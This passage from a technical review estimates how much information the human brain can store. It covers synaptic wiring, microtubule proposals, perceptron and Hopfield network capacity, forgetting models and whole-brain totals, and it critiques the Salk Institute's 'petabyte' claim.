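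These voltages store nothing lasting, but they affect how a stored value is read. A synapse of fixed strength has a larger effect when the sending neuron is already slightly excited. If the receiving neuron gets no other signal of that excitation, it responds as it would to a stronger synapse, so the variation is another source of noise in a capacity estimate.

### Which neurons connect

A brain can also store information by growing a synapse in one place and not another. In 2004, Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda argued that this gives the cortex a large capacity, because each neuron connects to only a fraction of the neurons it could reach. *Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses* summarises their reasoning: a sparsely connected network can be wired in very many functionally different ways.

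The number of bits follows from two measurements. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* takes a patch of cortex with 100,000 neurons below about one square millimetre of surface. About 50% of the possible pairs lie close enough to connect, and 10% actually do, so the network uses a fifth of its opportunities. Shannon's entropy formula then gives the following (own calculation, assuming each opportunity is independent and any pattern is equally available):

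- per possible connection: −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits
- per actual connection: 0.72 / 0.2 = 3.6 bits

*An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits* puts the fraction in use between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on neuron type, which would mean 4.7 to 2.9 bits per connection (own calculation).

A simpler count gives a much higher figure. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* sets an upper bound per synapse equal to the logarithm of the number of targets a new synapse could choose from. With 50,000 targets, that would be 15.6 bits (own calculation). But a neuron with 10,000 connections can't store 15.6 bits in each, because swapping two identical synapses leaves the wiring unchanged. Counting only the different sets of targets lowers the figure back to 3.6 bits per connection.

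This kind of storage is binary at each site, since a connection is either there or not. It is better established than most of the alternatives, because researchers have watched cortical neurons form and remove connections, and stimulation can double the share of pairs that connect. But 3.6 bits measures how varied the wiring could be, and variety can far exceed stored information, as the entropy of spine sizes showed. Development determines part of the wiring, neurons with similar responses tend to connect, and some synapses come and go even when an animal isn't learning. No experiment has measured how much of the 3.6 bits depends on experience.

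### Microtubules

The largest claims concern microtubules, hollow tubes 25 nanometres wide that help shape cells and serve as tracks for transport. Their building blocks, proteins called tubulins, form a regular lattice. Craddock, Tuszynski and Hameroff (2012), in *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, propose that CaMKII, the enzyme that helps start LTP, writes memories into this lattice. An active CaMKII molecule extends six arms on each side, and each arm can attach a phosphate group to a protein. In their computer model, six arms line up with six tubulins. If each arm either adds a phosphate or doesn't, these tubulins have 2⁶ = 64 possible states, which is 6 bits, although one passage of the paper gives 64 bits. Versions with more options per tubulin have 729 or 5,281 states (9.5 or 12.4 bits).

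The evidence consists of modelling, in which the enzyme and the lattice match in size and their electric charges should attract each other. Craddock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where on tubulin CaMKII attaches phosphate. In the region where experiments suggest it does, the only site with the enzyme's usual target sequence is buried between the two halves of the protein. The experiment they cite also used tubulin that had not yet formed microtubules, and the phosphate stopped it from assembling and from binding MAP2, a protein that links microtubules together. For the proposal to work, phosphate would have to do nearly the opposite, marking places on a finished microtubule where such proteins attach.

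The model also doesn't make clear how experience would choose the pattern. A rise in calcium may determine how many of the six arms become active, but nothing in the model lets it determine which ones. The patch would then record at most a number from 0 to 6, or 2.8 bits, and the rest of the pattern would be random (own calculation). The supply of blank sites also looks inadequate. Craddock and colleagues calculate that writing at the maximum rate would take 10¹⁹ phosphate groups per second across the brain and use about 2% of its energy. They also estimate that the brain has 10¹⁹ tubulins, so writing at that rate would fill them all in a second, and writing at a hundredth of that rate would fill them in under two minutes (own calculation).

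Later papers extend the idea but don't report the missing experiment. *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* (2022) says that microtubules in dendrites and cell bodies can remain stable over a lifetime. The proposal requires stable microtubules, but the phosphate pattern on them would also have to last. *Internal Clocks, mGluR7 and Microtubules* (2020) suggests that microtubules store the intervals that Purkinje cells learn, which at least connects the idea to a memory that physiologists can measure.

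### What a tenfold change would take

If each of the brain's 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses stores one bit, a tenfold larger total would need another 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits from other forms of storage, which is 9 more bits per synapse, or about 16,000 per neuron. The table compares each form of lasting storage with the binary total and includes persistent firing for scale. Every row generously assumes that the mechanism works throughout the brain.

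| Proposed store | Assumed content | Added bits (own calculation) | Multiple of the binary total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent firing | 12 levels per neuron | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.002 |
| Excitability | 10 bits per neuron | 10¹² | 0.006 |
| Learned intervals, one per neuron | 2 bits each | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.001 |
| Learned intervals, one per synapse | 2 bits each | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 |
| Wiring | 3.6 bits per synapse | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 |
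| RNA | one writable strand of 8,100 bases per neuron | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| Microtubules | 6 bits per 7 tubulins | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 48,000 |

Only the last two could raise the total tenfold on these assumptions. Supporters of molecular memory have suggested RNA, among other molecules. Each RNA base can be one of four kinds and so holds two bits, so a single long strand per neuron would have enough room. But nobody has found a process that writes an experience into the sequence and another that reads it back. Microtubules would have far more room, but there is even less evidence that they store memories.

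Wiring comes closer to changing the total tenfold if synaptic strength stores very little. One estimate from some pairs of cortical synapses is only about 0.4 bits per synapse, and 3.6 bits of wiring would be nine times that. But the 0.4 excludes random variation and the 3.6 includes it, so the true ratio is probably smaller. Wiring is the best-supported way to multiply the total severalfold, while the well-supported forms of storage in single neurons barely affect it.

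Gallistel and colleagues describe an experiment that could change this assessment. If researchers found the molecule that stores a Purkinje cell's learned interval, they could alter it and check whether the cell's next pause had the length the code predicts. To change the estimate of the brain's total capacity much, they would also have to show that one neuron can hold thousands of such values.

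## Converting strength levels into usable memory

A synapse with 26 possible strengths has a raw capacity of 4.7 bits, but its usable capacity may be far smaller, because whether a neuron fires depends on the sum of inputs from thousands of synapses. Many different sets of strengths lead to the same firing, so the differences between those sets store no information that the rest of the brain can use.

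### What one neuron can learn

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a simple model of a neuron. It multiplies each of N inputs by a synaptic strength, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has to learn p random input patterns, each with a randomly chosen answer of "fire" or "stay silent". Each answer is one bit, so a perceptron that gets them all right holds p bits in N synapses.

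With continuous strengths of unlimited precision, the limit is two patterns per synapse. Thomas Cover had reached this figure by counting, and Elizabeth Gardner confirmed it in 1988 with methods from statistical physics. Cover counted how many of the possible lists of yes-or-no answers to p patterns a neuron with N synapses can produce. That share equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in p − 1 coin tosses. A neuron with 100 synapses can therefore learn about 93% of all lists of 180 answers, half of all lists of 200 and only 9% of lists of 220 (own calculation). The drop around 2N gets sharper as the number of synapses grows.

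The limit is lower for binary strengths. N binary synapses have only 2ᴺ possible settings, so they can produce at most 2ᴺ answer lists and can't learn more than N random answers. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, calculated that the actual limit is about 0.83N. Unlimited precision therefore raises the limit by a factor of 2/0.83, or about 2.4.

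Krauth and Mézard also give a geometric argument that helps explain why the gain is so small. They treat every possible set of continuous strengths as a point on a sphere in N dimensions, with the 2ᴺ binary settings scattered over its surface. Each pattern the neuron has to learn rules out part of the surface, so the region of acceptable settings shrinks. Once the region covers only about 1/2ᴺ of the surface, it typically contains just one binary setting. Gardner's formula puts this point at 0.85N patterns, close to the result of the full calculation. Continuous strengths can still reach the region after that, until it disappears at 2N patterns. Extra levels add points to the surface, so the neuron can learn more patterns, but never more than 2N.

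Mathematicians have since proved the limit for continuous strengths. For binary strengths, *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) support the figure of 0.83 with theorems that each depend on a mathematical condition. The limit for a synapse with 26 levels must lie between these two, so in this task the synapse stores at most 2 of its 4.7 bits.

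These limits assume the best possible strengths, whatever learning rule finds them. With continuous strengths, it is enough to use a simple rule that shifts each strength slightly in the direction that would have helped whenever the neuron gives a wrong answer. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, notes that this rule is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists. But it needs a teacher that supplies the right answers and repeated passes through the patterns, and a brain often has neither.

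The perceptron's strengths can also be positive or negative, while a real synapse usually either excites or inhibits and can't switch. Fixing the sign of one strength restricts the neuron in the same way as storing one more pattern, so fixing all N signs reduces the capacity from 2N patterns to N, or one bit per synapse (own calculation, assuming inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative).

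The limit of 2 applies only to yes-or-no answers, so a neuron with more possible outputs could store more per synapse. If a neuron had to produce one of 16 firing rates, each correct answer would be worth four bits. N strengths can in principle meet N such targets, just as N equations can be solved for N unknowns, and the neuron would then hold four bits per synapse (own calculation). However, this would require very precise strengths and an almost noiseless total input, which unreliable synapses like those in the hippocampus can't provide.

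### Recalling whole patterns

A perceptron only classifies its inputs, but the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, recalls entire patterns of activity. Every neuron connects to every other, and when the network starts from part of a stored pattern, it settles into the full pattern. For each memory, its Hebbian learning rule raises the weight of the connection between two neurons by one step if they are in the same state and lowers it by one step if they differ.

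A network of this kind can store about 0.138 random patterns per neuron. With 1,000 neurons, that is 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, held in about a million connections, or 0.138 bits per connection. Each connection's strength is the sum of 138 steps up or down, which has an entropy of 4.6 bits (own calculation). This is almost the same as the published figure for a hippocampal synapse, but the network can recover only 3% of those 4.6 bits. The share is 6% if we count the two connections between each pair of neurons as one, since they have the same strength.

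Since so little of the precision is used, removing it does little harm. Krauth and Mézard cite a result by Haim Sompolinsky, who reduced every strength to +1 or −1 after learning and found that the network could still store about 0.1 patterns per neuron, a little over a quarter less than before. The reduced strengths still have a correlation of 0.80 with the originals (own calculation, assuming the originals follow a bell curve), and each neuron adds up so many connections that the rounding errors largely cancel.

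But Sompolinsky's network rounds its strengths only after it has finished learning. Feng and Brunel (2024) point out in *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* that its synapses must hold every graded change until then. A synapse that is binary throughout learning cannot accumulate these changes, and this affects memory capacity far more than the rounding does.

### New memories erase old ones

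In the early 1990s, Daniel Amit led a project to build a Hopfield-like network on an electronic chip. According to Fusi, the chip's synapses held their states with little difficulty, but new memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could store almost nothing. In an analysis published in 1994, Amit and Fusi traced the problem to the assumption, which theorists had thought harmless, that synaptic strengths can grow without limit. In Hopfield's model, this lets a new memory add to the total and leave the old contributions in place, but a real synapse has a maximum and a minimum strength.

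In a simple model with binary synapses, new memories gradually overwrite old ones. Suppose each new memory assigns every synapse a random state, strong or weak. Each synapse takes on its assigned state with probability q, and if it does, it loses all trace of what it held before. After t further memories, the share of synapses that still hold a given memory is q(1 − q)ᵗ. An observer who could see all N synapses would detect the memory with a signal-to-noise ratio of √N × q(1 − q)ᵗ, and the memory is lost when this ratio falls below about 1.

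With 100 million synapses and q = 0.5, a new memory starts with a ratio of 5,000 but lasts only until about 12 more have been stored. Multiplying the number of synapses by 100 extends this by only three memories. If the synapses are much slower to change, a memory can last while about 3,700 others are stored, but it starts with a ratio of only 2.7, barely enough to detect (own calculations). A network that learns quickly also forgets quickly, which theorists call the trade-off between plasticity and stability.

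Extra strength levels help because when a synapse moves one step at a time, later memories take longer to overwrite its earlier strength. Fusi and Laurence Abbott showed in 2007 that if a synapse has to pass through m levels to reach its limits, memories last up to m² times as long, which would be up to 676 times for 26 levels. But the number of memories still grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. If all 100 million synapses had 26 levels and took one step for every memory, a memory would last until roughly a thousand others had been stored (own calculation). That is far more than 12, but still fewer than slow binary synapses achieve, and very few for so many synapses.

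The way a synapse's strength is limited makes a smaller difference. Its strength could change in smaller steps as it nears the maximum, rather than stopping abruptly there. Van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett (2012), in *Soft-bound Synaptic Plasticity Increases Storage Capacity*, found that shrinking the steps this way improves several measures of performance by about 18%.

### Hidden states that protect a memory

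A synapse can also protect its memories by becoming harder to change. In the cascade model, which Fusi, Patrick Drew and Abbott published in 2005, a synapse has only two strengths but several hidden states for each. A synapse that has just become strong can easily become weak again. If later memories would also strengthen it, its strength stays the same, but it moves into deeper states from which it is less and less likely to switch. When it does switch, it returns to the most changeable state of the other strength. At any moment, synapses therefore differ in how easily they store new memories and how long they keep old ones.

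In this model, a memory fades in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. Both its initial signal and its lifetime grow with √N, so increasing one no longer requires reducing the other.

*Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) improves on this with a synapse that works like a row of connected beakers. The water level in the first beaker is the synaptic strength, and learning adds or removes water there. Water then flows slowly down the row. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and the tubes between them get narrower, so the levels further along change much more slowly. Water can also flow back, so the later beakers gradually restore the first one's level after a brief disturbance.

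A memory's strength in this model falls as 1/√t, and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses. With ten beakers, the slowest process spans about two million memories, or four years at one memory a minute (own calculation from the model's formula). For a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate that memory capacity could be almost 10⁷ times that of earlier models with limited strengths.

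| Synapse | Growth of memory lifetime with N synapses | Effect of 100 times as many synapses (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, quick to change | log N | about 3 more memories |
| 26 strengths, one step per memory | log N | about 300 more memories |
| Two strengths, slow to change | √N | 10 times as many memories |
| Cascade model | √N | 10 times as many |
| Connected beakers | N / log N | about 80 times as many |
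| Unlimited strength | N | 100 times as many |

The beaker model uses a lot of raw capacity to achieve this. In one version with 12 beakers, Benna and Fusi gave the first beaker 35 distinguishable levels and steadily reduced the number to two in the last, with almost no loss of performance. Such a synapse has up to 46 bits of internal state (own calculation), most of it in variables that would not show up in spine size. This internal state serves to make memories last, but it does not add 46 bits of recoverable content.

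The model also depends on conditions that a brain may not meet. Benna and Fusi found that it tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, but its performance drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. Like the binary calculation, the model measures what an observer could detect by looking at every relevant synapse. The brain has to rely on the firing of neurons, which may reveal much less.

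Long-lasting memories can also amount to few bits, since a network can keep many memories so faintly that each one holds little information. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, compared a six-state cascade synapse with an ordinary synapse that had six strengths and the best possible learning rule. The ordinary synapse always stored more information, except when the number of synapses was small and the two performed equally well.

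Feng and Brunel studied a synapse with graded strengths that drift towards one of two preferred values, like the two broad size classes in mouse visual cortex. Capacity grew with the logarithm of the network's size when there was only one preferred value and a fixed rate of drift, but as a power of the size when there were two. A stronger pull towards the preferred values reduced capacity in a noiseless network but made memories more robust when there was noise. The two size classes may therefore be useful because they keep memories stable, even though they store fewer bits than a continuous range would.

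### Bits per synapse under continual learning

In the models discussed so far, each memory affects most synapses. Brain activity is usually sparse, with only a small fraction f of neurons taking part in any one memory. If learning strengthens only the connections between two active neurons, each memory strengthens at most f² of the synapses. At f = 1%, that is one synapse in 10,000, so new memories overwrite old ones much more slowly. Each memory also contains less information, because most neurons are off.

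Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, calculated how much information networks of binary neurons and binary synapses can store. The most efficient case is the Willshaw model, in which every synapse starts off and switches on permanently the first time both its neurons are active together. It can store 0.69 bits per synapse, but if it keeps learning, all its synapses eventually switch on and every memory is lost. A network that can also switch synapses off, and is shown each pattern only once, stores 0.083 bits per synapse.

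Networks with continuous strengths lose capacity too. Dubreuil and colleagues note that a gradually forgetting version of the Hopfield network stores only about 0.05 bits per synapse, compared with 0.14 for the original. Repeating the patterns helps more than making the strengths more precise. If the binary network sees each pattern many times and changes slowly, it stores 0.35 bits per synapse, even when strengthening and weakening are equally common.

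All these figures are for infinitely large networks, and Dubreuil and colleagues found that networks of realistic size store far less per synapse. With 10,000 neurons, the network that sees each pattern once stores 7,800 patterns, or about 0.013 bits per synapse. The network that learns by repetition stores 70,000, or about 0.08 bits (own calculations from their formula). These figures are more relevant to the brain than those for infinite networks, because a neuron in the brain has thousands of inputs rather than millions. They count only perfect recall, but allowing small errors lets the first network store only about a third more patterns.

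Dubreuil and colleagues expect that a few more levels per synapse would not change their results much. Barrett and van Rossum tested this directly, but on a simpler task in which one neuron tells familiar patterns from new ones. In the best case, binary synapses stored about 0.11 bits each, the same as continuous synapses with no limit on their strength.

Binary synapses compare less favourably when a neuron has a very large number of them. Beyond a critical number, which is higher for sparser activity, the information per binary synapse falls inversely with the square root of the number of synapses. Storage then grows in proportion to the number of strength levels before reaching a plateau, so eight levels can store up to four times as much as two. For binary synapses and patterns in which 0.5% of inputs are active, Barrett and van Rossum put the critical number near 10,000, which is about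 how many synapses a hippocampal neuron has. Extra levels add little if activity is that sparse, but they could matter a good deal if it is denser.

The best learning rule doesn't use all the levels equally either. For dense patterns and many synapses, it leaves most synapses at the two ends of the strength range and few in the middle. An anatomist who assumed every level was equally common would overestimate even the raw capacity of such a network.

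### Many noisy synapses or a few precise ones

Precise synapses take up resources that a brain could use to build more synapses. In *Optimal information storage in noisy synapses under resource constraints* (2006), Lav Varshney, Per Jesper Sjöström and Dmitri Chklovskii treated brain tissue volume as the scarce resource and looked for the arrangement that would store the most information per unit of volume. Like real cortex, the best arrangement had noisy synapses, widely varying synaptic strengths and sparse connections between neurons.

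Under Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, many small, noisy synapses can hold more information than one large, precise synapse of the same total volume. This is because capacity grows in proportion to the number of synapses but only with the logarithm of their signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the ratio of signal power to noise power in a synapse is proportional to its volume. A synapse with a ratio of 100 holds at most ½ log₂ 101, or 3.3 bits. Dividing the same volume among ten synapses gives each a ratio of 10, and together they hold at most 17 bits. Dividing it among a hundred gives each a ratio of 1 and raises the total to at most 50 bits (own calculations).

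This division has a limit because every synapse also needs a stretch of axon and dendrite. If this wiring takes up as much volume as two units of signal-to-noise ratio, storage per unit of volume is highest at a ratio of about 2.6, where each synapse holds 0.9 bits (own calculation with an illustrative wiring volume). A brain under strong pressure to save space should therefore have many synapses of about one bit each rather than fewer synapses of 4.7 bits.

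This calculation also concerns raw capacity, and it assumes a code that makes the best possible use of every noisy synapse. Storing memories takes energy as well as volume. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* models the energy synapses use to change and maintain their strength. Giving the model synapse a second stable state, so that it works like a switch, greatly increases the accuracy and lifetime of its memories but only slightly increases its energy use.

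### Information held by groups of connections

Dividing a network's total information by its number of synapses can be misleading, because a group of synapses may hold information that none of them holds alone. If two binary synapses always match after one event and always differ after another, reading either synapse alone gives no information about which event happened, but reading both identifies it. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* tests for this synergy in its simulated networks.

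The evidence for synergy is modest. The exponent of 1.1 for the growth of information with the number of connections is rounded from two fitted values, 1.07 and 1.05, and both 95% confidence intervals include 1, the value that would mean no synergy. A separate test found that information per connection rises slightly with group size. The groups had at most 20 connections, so the result is weak evidence about the thousands of synapses on a real neuron.

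The same paper extrapolates to whole networks and concludes that the number of patterns held in the connections grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.2, faster than the number a Hopfield network can recall. It treats this as an upper limit on recall. Recall works only through the connections, so it can't produce more information about a pattern than they contain, and it usually produces less. The estimate that a hippocampal synapse holds 2.3 bits about its own history is also an upper limit on usable memory, because the information may be present in the synapse without any neuron being able to use it.

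The networks in the paper have continuous strengths with no upper limit and no noise, and their learning rule only adds to the existing values. This lets them avoid the overwriting that limits real synapses.

### A range for usable bits

A reasonable range for usable capacity is 0.01 to 1 bit per synapse, or about 0.2% to 21% of the published 4.7 bits. The low end corresponds to a network of 10,000 neurons that is exposed to each memory once, recalls it perfectly and keeps learning. The high end corresponds to a neuron with fixed-sign synapses that learns from a perfect teacher with as many repetitions as it needs. The most plausible single value is about 0.1 bit, which fits networks that learn by repetition but still have to forget.

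The true value could lie outside this range. Nearly all the models store unrelated random patterns, whereas people's experiences overlap heavily. A brain that stores only what is new about each experience would remember more events with the same number of bits, but one that fails to remove the overlap could do worse than the models. Real neurons may also process inputs separately on different dendrites, which could let them use more of the information their synapses hold. The range excludes information stored by forming new connections, which would have to be added.

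The uncertainty about how a brain learns is therefore much larger than the uncertainty about strength levels. Moving from binary to continuous strengths multiplies usable capacity by 2.4 in the perceptron and by about 1.4 in the Hopfield network, and leaves it unchanged in the best case for recognising familiar patterns. Only a neuron with more synapses than it can use efficiently would gain as much capacity as the raw figures suggest.

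## Adding up a total for the whole brain

To estimate the brain's total capacity in bytes, a forecaster multiplies the synapse count by the bits per synapse and divides by eight. The forecaster also has to say whether the bits are raw or usable. Both inputs are uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. If the synapse count could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the bits per synapse by a factor of 10, the total could be wrong by a factor of 20.

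### How many synapses there are

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, so AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* extrapolates from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Studies that sampled neocortical tissue estimated that the neocortex has 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. It takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses 44% of its energy. If synapses are spread in proportion to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if they are spread in proportion to energy use, it has 2.3 times as many. AI Impacts therefore estimates that the whole brain has 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

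That range reflects only the uncertainty about the rest of the brain. Textbook figures for the cortex run from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10¹⁴, and applying the same multipliers to them gives 0.8–5.5 × 10¹⁴ for the whole brain (own calculation).

More recent figures fall mostly within this wider range. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) puts 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebrum and gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each pyramidal neuron in the cortex. If all 16 billion neurons had that many, the total would be 0.16 to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses (own calculation). The other 70 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, but most of them are granule cells with only a few synapses each. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) uses about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, and Psychiatric Times (2026) mentions "several hundred trillion". None of these is a new count, so their agreement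 is weak evidence.

Some higher totals come from mistakenly applying the average number of synapses per neocortical neuron to the whole brain. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) multiplies 7,000 synapses by all 86 billion neurons and gets 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. AI Impacts had already noticed the same error on Wikipedia.

### Totals for different numbers of bits

The table uses AI Impacts' range of 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

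| Bits per synapse | Basis | Raw or usable | Total in terabytes (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | networks that learn by repetition but still have to forget | usable | 2.3–4 |
| 0.5 | a very efficient memory network | usable | 11–20 |
| 1 | a binary synapse with equally common states | raw | 23–40 |
| 4.7 | 26 levels in rat hippocampus | raw | 106–188 |
| 8 | one byte, by assumption | raw | 180–320 |

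The estimate in the second row is already generous. According to *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*, it is widely believed but unproved that networks that complete a pattern from part of it can store at most a fraction of a bit per synapse.

The last row is the calculation on AI Impacts' storage page. Replacing its one byte per synapse with the measured 4.7 bits (26 levels) lowers the total by 41%, but a forecaster who had assumed binary synapses would have to raise their total almost fivefold.

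The 4.7-bit figure was measured in rat hippocampus, so applying it to the whole brain also means extending it to human neocortex, which contains between 44% and 78% of the synapses in AI Impacts' count. At 4.7 bits each, the neocortical synapses would hold 82 terabytes. Paired synapses in mouse visual cortex appear to store only about 0.39 bits each of information about their shared history. At 0.39 bits per synapse, the human neocortex would hold about 7 terabytes (own calculations).

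At 0.1 bit per synapse, the brain's usable capacity comes to 3 terabytes, assuming 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the middle of AI Impacts' range on a logarithmic scale. Using 0.01 to 1 bit per synapse and AI Impacts' full range of synapse counts gives 0.2 to 40 terabytes. If the count were known to be exactly 2.4 × 10¹⁴, the range would still be 0.3 to 30 terabytes (own calculations), so a more accurate count would hardly narrow it. These totals leave out any information stored by forming new connections, which could add 81 to 144 terabytes of raw capacity at 3.6 bits per synapse (own calculation).

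### Where the figure of 10 to 100 terabytes comes from

AI Impacts' best guess is 10 to 100 terabytes, rather than its own figure of 180–320 terabytes. The range comes from a 2012 article by the journalist Forrest Wickman, who wrote that most computational neuroscientists put human storage capacity between 10 and 100 terabytes, though guesses overall ranged from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes (2,500 terabytes). He explained the calculation as 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, which gives 100 terabytes, the top of the range.

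AI Impacts (2015) could not tell whether the experts with lower figures had assumed fewer synapses or less storage in each, so it could not adjust their estimates to its own synapse count and kept the range unchanged. It published the page in July 2015, four months before the 26-level count appeared, and its 2020 update does not use the new figure.

The best guess therefore rests on a journalist's summary of expert opinion. It also implies much less storage per synapse than the calculation beside it. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 32 terabytes, or about one bit for each of 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses (own calculation). A forecaster who accepted 4.7 bits per synapse would have to raise an estimate based on the best guess but lower one based on the byte-per-synapse figure.

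### The petabyte claim

When Bartol and colleagues published the 26-level count, the press reported that the brain could hold about a petabyte, ten times more than scientists had thought. The paper's main text gives no total for the whole brain. The petabyte figure appears in the Salk Institute's press release, *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016), where Terry Sejnowski, a senior author of the paper, says the measurements "increase conservative estimates by a factor of 10 to at least a petabyte".

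A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Storing that much at 4.7 bits per synapse would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, five to nine times AI Impacts' count. With AI Impacts' count, each synapse would have to hold 25 to 44 bits, and even 25 bits would require about 34 million distinguishable sizes (own calculations). The inflated synapse count in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* also falls short of a petabyte, giving 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 350 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse.

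The factor of ten originally referred to the number of synapse sizes. Bartol says in the release that there are ten times more discrete sizes than previously thought, which only triples the number of bits. The release also says that scientists had thought a hippocampal synapse could store one or two bits, so 4.7 bits would be 2.4 to 4.7 times as much. The mistake came from the researchers rather than journalists. R&D World's *Brain's Memory Capacity is 10 Times Greater Than Previously Thought* (2016) quotes their own summary, which says total capacity "may have been underestimated by an order of magnitude".

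The release doesn't identify the "conservative estimates" it multiplied by ten. A likely candidate is 100 terabytes, the figure given by both Wickman's calculation and Smithsonian Magazine's *Your Brain, By the Numbers*, because ten times that is a petabyte. Wickman's calculation already assumes eight bits in each of 10¹⁴ synapses, so multiplying its result by ten assumes 80 bits in each. Using the measured 4.7 bits with the same synapse count gives 59 terabytes (own calculation), so if the release started from 100 terabytes, the new measurement should have lowered the estimate.

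Mistaking bits for bytes would also produce a total of about a petabyte. Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* (2016) first reported 4.7 bytes per synapse and later corrected this to bits. With AI Impacts' synapse count, 4.7 bytes per synapse gives 850 to 1,500 terabytes (own calculation). The Salk release gives the correct unit, so there is no evidence that its petabyte figure came from this mistake, but a reader who makes the same mistake will think the figure is right.

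The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) repeats the tenfold claim for the later count of 24 sizes. Bartol was more cautious in 2016, when he told Scientific American that a precise measurement of whole-brain capacity was still "a long way off".

An older claim of 2.5 petabytes has a different problem. *Sci-hype* (2012), a post on a personal blog, quotes the memory researcher Paul Reber as saying that the brain has more than a trillion connections and that each neuron helps with many memories at once, "exponentially increasing" capacity to around 2.5 petabytes. The post rightly questions how a trillion connections could hold that much. Each would have to store 20,000 bits (own calculation). Sharing synapses among memories greatly increases the number of patterns a network can represent, but a thousand binary synapses still hold only 1,000 bits.

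The total can exceed a petabyte if it includes everything needed to describe each synapse. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) estimates six petabytes, allowing about six bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses. Those six bytes include 10 to 13 bits for the synapse's position on the neuron and 8 bits for the state of each side. The total is the size of a file describing the synapses, and much of that file would be the same whatever the person had learned.

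### Earlier totals and what they counted

The mathematician John von Neumann gave one of the first totals, 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He assumed that 10¹⁰ neurons each take in about 14 bits per second for 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 60 years, and that the brain never truly forgets anything. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes this as a count of all the nerve impulses in a lifetime and considers it almost certainly too high. It measures how much information passes through the brain, which would equal the amount stored only if the brain kept a record of every impulse.

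Moravec assumed 10¹⁴ synapses storing one byte each, and Wickman later reported the same calculation. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, started with a similar figure, 5 to 10 bits per synapse, but divided it by ten to allow for redundancy. That left about one usable bit in each of 10¹⁵ synapses. Their total is close to Moravec's only because they assumed ten times as many synapses.

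In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated that a person's knowledge amounts to 10¹³ bits, from 10⁷ "chunks" of 10⁶ bits each. He put a detailed description of the brain at 10¹⁸ bits, allowing 10⁴ bits for each of 10¹⁴ connections to cover the pattern of connections and the concentrations of neurotransmitters. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also estimated the size of a detailed description, one that would let a computer simulate a particular brain. For a simulation of spiking neurons, they allowed eight bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections, including four to record which neurons the connection joins, for a total of 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Simulations that tracked proteins would need far more.

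The last column of the table shows each total divided by 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so that differences in the assumed synapse count do not affect the comparison.

| Estimate | What it counts | Terabytes | Bits per synapse (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | every impulse in a lifetime | 35 million | 1.2 million |
| Kurzweil, detailed description | connections and chemistry | 125,000 | 4,200 |
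| Sandberg and Bostrom | state of a spiking simulation | 8,000 | 270 |
| Collins and Jin | usable synaptic storage | 125 | 4.2 |
| Moravec | raw synaptic storage | 100 | 3.3 |
| Kurzweil, knowledge | items a person knows | 1.25 | 0.04 |

The estimates differ mostly because each author was trying to count something different, and only slightly because they disagreed about synapses. For example, a forecaster who takes the 8,000 terabytes as an estimate of human memory is using a figure calculated for a different purpose.

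### Estimates from what people learn

In *How Much do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) set anatomy aside and estimated how much information people retain from what they see, hear and read. According to Merkle, Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people studied text, pictures, words, short passages of music or nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes to days later. Many tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. To allow for lucky guesses, the experimenters often compared the results with those of people who had never seen the material.

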